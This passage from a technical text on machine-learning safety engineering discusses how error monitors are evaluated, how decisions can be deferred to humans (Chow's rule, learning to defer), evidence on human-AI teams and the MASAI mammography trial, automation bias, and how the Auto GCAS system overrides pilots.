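Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error in one situation in 10,000. The monitor catches 95 per cent of these errors and falsely flags 1 per cent of the other situations. The table shows the results for a million situations, at this false alarm rate and at one-tenth of it.

| Per million situations | Original monitor | Better monitor | Same monitor, higher threshold |
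|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous errors caught | 95 | 95 | 80 |
| Dangerous errors missed | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alarms for each true one | 106 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

With the original monitor, fewer than one alarm in 100 is justified. If the van assesses one situation a second, the monitor raises 36 false alarms an hour and misses a dangerous error about once every 56 hours. No automatic brake could operate like this, and a person who received the alarms would soon stop taking them seriously.

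A tenfold reduction in false alarms makes the alarms far more credible, but the number of missed errors stays at five only if the monitor itself improves. Raising the threshold of the same monitor lets more errors through. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the share caught falls to 80 per cent, which raises the number missed from five to 20.

Engineers can also make false alarms less disruptive. The van could ease off the throttle at a low score and brake fully only at a high one, as Cofer's taxiing aircraft slowed down before it stopped. Requiring two flagged images in a row would make false alarms rarer, but at 20 m/s the van would travel another 2 metres before responding. The reduction is smaller than multiplying the two images' false-alarm rates suggests, because a shadow that triggers one false alarm is usually still there in the next image.

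### Measuring what a monitor adds

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that compare a system with and without its monitor:

- Safety gain is the amount of hazard that the monitor removes.
- Residual hazard is the amount that remains despite the monitor.
- Availability cost is the amount of normal operation lost because of the monitor.

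Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model alone. In the simplest version, each wrong output counts as one unit of hazard, and each correct output that the monitor rejects counts as one unit of lost service. Suppose the detector is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 40 of those 50 outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones. The safety gain is 40/1,000 = 0.04, the residual hazard is 10/1,000 = 0.01, and the availability cost is 95/1,000 = 0.095.

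Rejecting images at random would also remove some hazard, so random rejection is the baseline for these figures. In this example the monitor rejects 135 images, or 13.5 per cent. Rejecting that share at random would catch 13.5 per cent of the errors, for a safety gain of about 0.007, so the monitor does far better than chance.

Published monitors do not always pass this check. The next table uses Dario and colleagues' reported results for their runway detector on the unaltered test images. The last column is calculated from their figures.

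| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain monitor | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Input monitor | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Box monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the three monitors halve the hazard, but they also reject 39 per cent of the images that the detector got right. Only the box monitor is clearly better than chance. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but three monitors rejecting images at random would show much the same pattern. The comparison is a little unfair to the domain monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the approved approach even when the detector is right. Dario and colleagues consider availability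 too low for a safety-critical system.

Monitors have also done poorly in other comparisons. Ferreira and colleagues report that in a 2021 benchmark, most detectors of unusual inputs raised many false alarms and missed many errors when scored on whether they flagged the model's mistakes. In a small demonstration by Guerin and colleagues, a monitor built on an image classifier's own features had a safety gain of 0.074, the same as rejecting inputs at random. The demonstration was meant to illustrate their measures, not to produce the best monitor.

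Counting images can also mislead, because an error in one image may have no effect on the vehicle. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose learned detector had to find a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor checked each image's contrast and the consistency of detections over time, and any alarm stopped the car.

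The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors when judged image by image, with an availability cost of only 0.065. It did much worse when judged by accidents. About 15 per cent of the runs would have ended in an accident without it, and it prevented half of these, but the availability cost rose to 0.8. The higher figure is partly due to the set-up, since each run ended at the first emergency stop and an early false alarm therefore cut off the rest of the drive. The simulation also let the car stop instantly, which a real car cannot do.

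A false alarm can itself be dangerous. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site from camera images, and a monitor could reject candidate sites. If the monitor rejected every site, including the good ones, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor caught about 80 per cent of the unsafe candidates but reduced the hazard of the final choice by only about a third.

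### Errors that the model and the monitor share

The residual risk is the model's error rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate on those errors:

P(error passes) = P(model is wrong) × P(monitor misses it | model is wrong).

The monitor's miss rate has to be measured on the errors the model makes in real use. Suppose the van's detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the monitor missed 5 per cent of the errors in a laboratory test. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected miss in 20,000 pedestrians. But if half of the detector's misses on the road involve people in dark clothes at night, and the monitor fails to catch 60 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, its miss rate is 32.5 per cent. That gives one undetected miss in about 3,100 pedestrians.

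A monitor trained on the same data as the model is especially likely to share its errors. If the people who labelled the training images overlooked cyclists in front of dark hedges, the detector is trained to ignore such cyclists and the monitor is trained to classify the images as normal. For this reason, Guérin and colleagues distrust checks that look only for unusual inputs. If the monitor also uses the model's internal features, it cannot distinguish two scenes that the model represents in almost the same way.

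In the runway experiment, the detector was wrong on 81.6 per cent of the images with heavy noise added. The box monitor, which uses the detector's features, caught errors on only 4.7 per cent of the images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught more than twice as many errors. The input monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image.

Lidar reduces this dependence but does not remove it, so the van's makers should record how often the detector and the monitor fail together, which cannot be calculated from their separate error rates.

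### A test procedure

A team could test the monitor in five stages:

1. Collect separate data for each threat. Every kind of threat, from new object classes to deliberate manipulation, needs its own test set, because a good average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Images used for tuning must not come from the same scenes as those used for testing. Dario and colleagues divided their development images by runway for this reason, since pictures of one runway are too similar.
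2. Inject faults. Engineers can blur images, add noise, freeze the camera or delete a pedestrian from the detector's list. They should also disturb the monitor's own inputs, for example by shifting the lidar readings.
3. Simulate the whole system. The team runs each scene with and without the monitor and compares collisions and unnecessary stops. The simulation has to include the time needed to detect the error, send the command and build up braking. With the pedestrian 60 metres ahead, the van has 1.75 seconds before full braking must begin, so an alarm that arrives after two seconds should count as a miss. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had not.
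4. Run the monitor silently on the road. In this arrangement, often called shadow mode, the monitor records its alarms but cannot brake. The team learns how often it would have intervened in real traffic, but not how other drivers would have reacted.
5. Test again after every model update, and periodically even without one, because conditions change.

Silent operation reveals false alarms more easily than misses. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, note that correct labels are often unavailable during operation, so engineers use changes in the data as a proxy for falling performance. Labelling a random sample afterwards helps little when misses are rare. In the base-rate example, only about five in a million unflagged situations contain a dangerous error, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. A better method is to work backwards from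 later detections. If the detector finds a pedestrian at 20 metres, the team can check whether the pedestrian was already visible at 40 metres.

Updating the detector can change the monitor's performance even if the monitor stays the same. A box monitor built on the old network's features may be meaningless for the new one. An update may also correct mainly errors that the monitor already catches. Suppose the detector makes 50 errors and the monitor catches 40. If the new version corrects 30 of those 40, the detector makes only 20 errors, but ten still get past the monitor, so the residual hazard is unchanged.

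### How much testing a low failure rate requires

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To support a claim that the rate is below λ with 95 per cent confidence, the test must be so long that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

By the rule of three, it takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure to support a claim that the rate is below one per million hours. A hundred vans driving day and night would need almost three and a half years to log those hours. If one failure occurs, the test needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

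Testing the detector and the monitor separately still takes a very long time if the errors have to occur naturally. The van's makers would need about 3,000 error-free hours to show that the detector makes fewer than one dangerous error per 1,000 hours. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one error in 1,000, they would need it to catch about 3,000 errors without a miss. If the detector makes one error per 1,000 hours, collecting that many takes three million hours. Injecting faults produces errors much faster, but the result then depends on the monitor catching real errors as often as artificial ones.

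The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same and that test conditions resemble later use. Three million hours of summer driving, for example, would provide little evidence of how the software performs in November fog.

### Estimating failure by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose replacing the single failure rate with a separate estimate for each situation. Their method divides the operating domain into combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, and counts a component's successes and failures in each. Starting from no prior knowledge, the estimated success rate is

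(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2).

The added numbers prevent extreme estimates when there is very little data. For example, the test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula gives a success rate of one-third instead of zero, and the method marks the estimate as highly uncertain. When the conditions are uncertain, the method splits each result between them. If the estimated probability of rain is 80 per cent, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

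Herd and colleagues intend the method for data gathered in operation, including silent operation, but they tested it on simulated failures and an existing collection of labelled driving images. The detector found 65 per cent of the people in the driving images overall, but only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk, an estimated rate of 25 per cent. If the 22 observations are independent, the true rate probably lies between 10 and 44 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below the 65 per cent for clear daylight. So few of the images show fog that this weakness has little effect on the overall figure. The van's makers could exclude fog at dawn and dusk from the operating domain, or collect more data in those conditions before deciding.

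The method has several weaknesses, most of which Herd and colleagues acknowledge. It counts missing a distant person the same as missing one directly ahead. Old results keep their full weight even if the detector's performance has changed, and evidence filed under the wrong weather can make a dangerous situation look safer. The number of situations also grows quickly with each added condition. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which a fleet would rarely encounter. The estimate also leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list.

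## Dividing decisions between the model and a person

A team that knows where its model tends to fail can give some of the work to a person. The team can divide the work in advance, by function or by level of automation, or let the system choose case by case. Each arrangement improves decisions only if the person does better than the model on the work they receive.

### By function

In 1951 a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts compared people and machines in a report on air traffic control. They judged people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks and doing several things at once. Engineers who apply this comparison break a job into functions and give each one to a person or a machine, depending on which does it better.

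Some of these entries are out of date, since learned models now recognise many patterns that only people could recognise in 1951. A more lasting problem is that automating one function creates another. If software drives the van, somebody has to watch the software, and people's attention lapses when they supervise for long periods.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a finer division in 2000. Designers choose a level of automation from 1 to 10 separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time, and at level 7 it acts first and then informs the person. At level 10 it ignores the person. The van could choose detours at level 5, but emergency braking would need at least level 7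 because nobody could respond in time.

They advised designers to check first how the automation affects a person's workload, awareness, alertness and skills, and then how reliable it is and how serious the consequences of its errors are. They were more willing to accept high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information than for risky decisions. Leaving the decision to a person gives limited protection when the information comes from a learned detector. An operator who approves a detour using the van's list of obstacles cannot allow for an obstacle that the detector missed.

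### By level of automation

For road vehicles, the usual scheme is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. It assigns a level to each driving feature. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, although the car may still brake by itself in an emergency. The other levels are:

| Level | What the system does | Who has to notice a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
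| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its operating domain | The system, which then issues a takeover request. The driver must still notice obvious vehicle faults, such as a burst tyre |
| 4 | Also reaches a minimal risk condition without help | The system |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a person could drive | The system |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI into three levels. At Level 1 the software assists a person, at Level 2 the two work as a team, and at Level 3 the software decides and acts largely by itself. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover only Levels 1 and 2.

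Critics object that such schemes hide who must notice a failure. The level names omit the information in the table's last column, and readers cannot infer it from how much of the driving the system does. A Level 2 car may steer for hours, yet its driver has to catch every error. J3016 also classifies a feature by what its makers intend it to do. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver has to watch it, so the label would not show the dependence on the operator that proved fatal in Tempe.

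Silent failures are even harder to handle, because a Level 3 driving system can request a takeover only if it detects that something is wrong. If its detector misses a pedestrian and no monitor catches the error, the system makes no request, and the driver may not notice the pedestrian either, having been allowed to stop watching the road.

SAE presents its levels as descriptions, not safety requirements, and they are useful for telling a buyer what a feature is for. To judge whether the arrangement is safe, a team needs to record, for each failure in its hazard analysis, who or what will notice it, from which signal, and how much time remains. For the missed pedestrian, the answer might be a comparison with the lidar echoes, which takes half a second. A failure is not covered if its entry names an operator who has no signal to go on.

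### Chow's rule

Dividing work case by case lets the model handle the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a person. Suppose a hospital program grades eye scans and can defer any of them to a doctor. The hospital assigns a penalty of 100 to each wrong automatic grade and 4 to each deferral. The penalty for deferral includes 1 for the doctor's time and 3 for the doctor's expected mistakes, because the doctor grades 3 per cent of scans wrongly.

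If the model's probability of error on a scan is p, the expected costs are

automatic grade: 100p

deferral: 4.

Deferring is cheaper when 100p > 4, or p > 0.04. The choice for one scan does not affect the cost of another, so choosing the cheaper option for each scan minimizes the total cost. In general, the system should defer when p exceeds the cost of deferral divided by the cost of an error. The computer scientist C. K. Chow developed the theory behind this rule, including the relation between error and deferral rates, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

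Some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a form of the rule that accounts for this, in which the program defers when the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the loss from deferring. Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 100, a false alarm 10, and deferring 4. If P is the probability of disease, answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 100P and answering "diseased" has an expected loss of 10(1 − P). The program should therefore answer "healthy" when P is at most 4 per cent, answer "diseased" when P is at least 60 per cent, and defer everything in between. It needs far more certainty to clear a patient than to raise an alarm.

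The rule depends on calibration. Suppose the model's estimated error probability is 3 per cent for each of 1,000 scans, but the true figure is 8 per cent. The program keeps them all, at an expected cost of 3,000. The 80 errors cost 8,000, while deferring the scans would have cost 4,000, so the bad estimate adds a cost of 4 per scan. A wrong estimate does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true value. If the estimate is 10 per cent and the true figure is 30 per cent, the program defers the scan, as it would with the correct figure. Engineers should therefore check calibration most carefully around the threshold.

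Staff time can also run out. Suppose that 1,000 scans arrive each day and the doctors can read only 100 of them. The model's error probability is 20 per cent on 100 of the scans, 6 per cent on another 200 and 1 per cent on the remaining 700.

| Policy | Scans deferred | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defer nothing | 0 | 3,900 |
| Defer a random tenth | 100 | 3,910 |
| Defer the riskiest tenth | 100 | 2,300 |
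| Defer everything above 4% | 300 | 1,900 |

If there are too few doctors to review every scan above the 4 per cent threshold, the program should instead rank the scans by risk and send doctors the riskiest first. Here, it has to keep 200 scans that each have a 6 per cent probability of error. Keeping each one costs 2 more than sending it to a doctor, so the hospital should pay at most 2 above the existing cost of 4 for each extra scan its doctors could review. Sending doctors a random tenth of the scans costs slightly more than sending none, so human review is worthwhile here only if the model can identify which scans are risky.

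A hospital might instead tell a team with capacity for 100 scans to read all 300. Hurried doctors make more mistakes, so the deferral cost would probably rise, and the calculation would have to be redone with the new figure.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule with a fixed deferral cost of 4 assumes that the doctor is equally good at every scan, but a scan that is hard for the model may be easy or hard for the doctor. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of error, its expected cost is 10. If the doctor has a 2 per cent chance of error on the same scan, deferral has an expected cost of 2 + 1 = 3, which is 7 lower. If the doctor has a 20 per cent chance of error, deferral has an expected cost of 20 + 1 = 21, so the model should decide. The fixed rule would defer in both cases because the model's expected cost of 10 is greater than 4.

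Learning to defer trains the model to predict this difference. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) introduced the approach, with a model that learns which cases to hand to a later decision-maker, taking account of that decision-maker's accuracy and biases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) developed a version with stronger theory. Its method trains a classifier and a "rejector" together, using samples of the person's past decisions. The rejector chooses whether the classifier or the person decides each case.

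One way to do this is to give the network an extra output, "defer", alongside its usual classes. Softmax turns all the outputs into shares s. For a training scan with correct class y and a doctor's answer m, the loss in its simplest form is

−log s_y − [m = y] log s_defer.

The bracket equals 1 if the doctor was right and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes the network towards the correct class, and the second pushes it towards "defer" whenever the doctor was right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each class's share becomes proportional to its probability, and the share of "defer" to the doctor's probability of being right.

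Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a scan, and the doctor is right on 80 per cent of such scans. Dividing these four numbers by their sum of 1.8 gives shares of about 0.39, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.44. The last share, for "defer", is the largest, so the scan goes to the doctor. If the doctor were right only 60 per cent of the time, the first class would have the largest share. This simple version ignores the doctor's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general penalty for deferral, which adds a fixed amount for consulting the person to the penalty for the person's errors.

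The method needs training cases with the input, the correct answer and the person's own answer, preferably one given without seeing the model's. Few organisations have all three. A hospital often records only the agreed diagnosis, and it may not learn the correct answer for patients it sent home. The person must also have made enough mistakes to show a pattern. A doctor who gets 3 per cent wrong makes only 30 mistakes in 1,000 scans. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on missing expert answers and on controlling how much work each expert receives.

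The training also assumes that the person stays the same. The 2024 paper on loss functions defines the expert as a fixed predictor, but hospital staff and their performance change. Suppose the model has an 8 per cent chance of error on a group of scans and has learned to defer them to a doctor with a 2 per cent chance. Deferral costs 3 per scan, which is 5 less than using the model's prediction. If that doctor leaves and the replacement gets 12 per cent of such scans wrong, deferral costs 13 per scan, which is 5 more than using the model's prediction, but the program continues to defer them. The same doctor's error rate can also change through fatigue or practice, or because the hard cases now arrive one after another.

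*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses this problem, but researchers do not yet have a dependable solution. For now, a team can train on the answers of a whole department instead of one doctor. It can also have the model and the current staff independently grade a random sample of scans. If the sample shows that the staff's errors have changed, the team can return to Chow's rule with an updated average cost while it collects new data.

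### Whether combinations do better

Deferral assigns each case to either the model or the person. More often, the person sees the model's advice on every case and makes the final decision. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether such combinations perform better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They preregistered their plan, searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that measured the performance of the person, the AI and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which provided 370 comparisons.

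The study compared results from different tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

The combinations of people and models did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

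The average conceals large differences. When people outperformed the AI alone, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance, with a g of −0.54. One research team ran the same experiment with different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

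Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, people who were barely better than chance sometimes overruled correct advice. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations performed worse when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations gained 0.19 on average. That gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most operators of safety-critical systems choose from fixed options.

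Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. A typical study lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included such feedback. The team reanalysed the data and found an average g of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

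The objection is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the studies compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Berger and colleagues call the overall effect tentative. Feedback is also hard to provide. A radiologist who misses a woman's cancer may not learn of the mistake for two years, if at all.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the earlier review in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. By 26 October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons because most studies never tested the AI alone.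 The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage, so errors by the agents could have affected the results.

In the updated review, experiments in which people and AI did different parts of a task had better results. This fits the earlier review, but only three experiments there had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to be strong evidence. Neither review proves that dividing the work causes the improvement.

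A team should not use these averages to decide whether a particular system needs a person. The experiments mostly measured average performance, while an operator may be there to prevent one rare disaster. A person who slightly lowers a system's accuracy could still be worth having if they catch fatal errors. In some fields, the law requires human oversight regardless of its effect on accuracy. But a team can no longer assume that adding a person improves decisions, so it should test the person alone, the model alone and the two together on the errors that matter most.

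### Breast screening

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence from real practice. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram and recall the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. In Sweden's MASAI trial, described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. If the program failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

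The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program could also mark suspicious areas. The radiologists looked first without the marks, then with them. They were to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision.

The first analysis covered about 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
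|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists therefore spent most of their time on examinations with very few cancers. By Chow's reasoning, letting the program clear scores of 1 to 7 alone would be justified only if missing one of these cancers were less serious than having radiologists do about 5,000 readings. The trial did not test this. The table also shows that the scale was miscalibrated for this population. The program's makers meant each score to cover about a tenth of examinations, but a score of 10 covered only 7 per cent. A screening programme that planned its staffing on the intended figure would have set aside more time for second readings than it needed.

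*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on all the nearly 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

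| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

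The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The upper end of that interval is within the limit, but the result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may be dangerous tumours found early, and others may be growths that would never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive grade of in situ cancer, which is reassuring, but data from later screening rounds are needed to determine how many of the additional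 cancers were harmless.

The trial also compared whole procedures, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the recall instruction. All the readings were done at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists, with one make of X-ray machine and one version of the program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* later found that a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1 per cent for the version in the trial. An update can therefore change which women get a second radiologist, even if the threshold stays at 10.

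### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong advice over correct evidence or one's own correct judgement. To measure it, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion of cancer, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

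When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81 to 25 per cent among the moderately experienced, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the very experienced. The very experienced group did best but still got more than half of these cases wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, found a sharper difference. Nine readers judged scans with and without AI findings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 23 per cent of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63 per cent without the AI. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings, though each group made only 30 such readings.

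These results are compatible with those of the Swedish trial. Dratsch and colleagues isolated the effect of bad advice, which made up 30 per cent of suggestions, while the trial measured the combined effect of good and bad advice on patients. The errors Dratsch and colleagues measured were also wrong ratings on a scale, which are less serious than missed cancers. Based on their figures for very experienced radiologists, overall accuracy would be about 71 per cent if 30 per cent of the advice were wrong, and about 80 per cent if 5 per cent were wrong. This assumes that people do not rely on the AI more as it improves, but they may well do so, and Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could itself increase reliance over time.

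The trial's designers hoped that a low score from the AI would make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women, and that a high score would make them look harder. False alarms did not increase significantly. The danger is that the program gives a low score to a mammogram that shows cancer, because only one radiologist then reads it, after seeing the reassuring score. In the comparison of program versions, the version used in the trial gave scores below 10 to 55 per cent of interval cancers, although many interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram.

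Another approach is to have the model and the people judge each case separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the examination went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This performed better than two radiologists alone. It prevents the AI from influencing the first readings, but radiologists still have to do all of them.

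## Deciding who prevails when operator and machine disagree

In a moving vehicle, the operator and an automatic safeguard may give opposite commands at the same moment, and the vehicle can carry out only one. A radiologist can take a minute to weigh a program's advice, but the operator may not have time to resolve the conflict, so the designers have to decide in advance which command prevails.

### Three ways to assign authority

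Designers can let the operator override the machine at any time. The operator may know something that the sensors cannot detect, and can correct for a fault in the safeguard. If a van brakes for a cloud of exhaust on a railway crossing, a driver who can cancel the braking can get it off the tracks. But the power to override protects nobody when the operator is unconscious, distracted or wrong.

Designers can let the machine override the person within a narrow limit and leave the person in control the rest of the time. The machine can then act even if the person cannot, and because the override does only one thing, engineers can verify it thoroughly.

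Authority can also depend on how much time is left and who has the better information. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart because they see all the traffic and can plan minutes ahead. When a collision is less than a minute away, authority passes to equipment on board the two aircraft, which can react faster. Everyone involved must know when authority shifts.

In many cases the van can follow a simpler rule and brake whenever either the driver or the safeguard brakes, because slowing down is usually safer. Two aircraft on a collision course have no such default, because climbing is safe for one only if the other does not climb too.

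### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the F-16 student pilot over Arizona, overrides pilots within a narrow limit to prevent them from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Engineers tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16's accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite six different warning systems. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and these often came so early that alert pilots ignored them or switched them off. Burns was promoting the system that replaced them, and other changes in flying may have hidden some benefit, but the warnings clearly did not solve the problem.

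Auto GCAS works as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, the system locates the aircraft on the map with GPS and inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's own movements.
3. It builds a profile of the highest points ahead and adds a safety buffer.
4. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
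5. If that path would touch the profile, the system carries out the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

This is Simplex switching with a human as the main controller. The system uses time instead of a fixed altitude, because an altitude that is safe in a shallow dive may be too low in a steep one.

To find out how late the system could wait to act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this led to a criterion of 1.5 seconds of "time available", the time left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a later activation does not interfere. Air Force Magazine reports that the system activates with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. In the Arizona dive,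 the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so 0.8 seconds amounted to over 700 feet.

The designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order:

- Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable. It must not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly.
- Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to land, fly low and fly in close formation without unwanted manoeuvres.
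- Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is the system's lowest priority because a sudden climb at the wrong moment can itself kill, and because the system can't protect pilots who have switched it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

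The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, start it manually or turn the system off. A "min" setting reduces the safety buffers so that pilots can fly low-level missions without giving up all protection. Pilots trusted the system more because it had an off switch. A conscious pilot can also help with the manoeuvre, as the first pilot the system saved did by pulling 7 g.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about 0.18 per cent, provided that the tests were independent and resembled real use. Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) describes the Arizona rescue in May 2016 as the fourth confirmed save. In later, undated counts, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September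 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and a count of saves is weaker evidence than a fall in the accident rate. Both pilot counts exceed the ten lives that the Air Force once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

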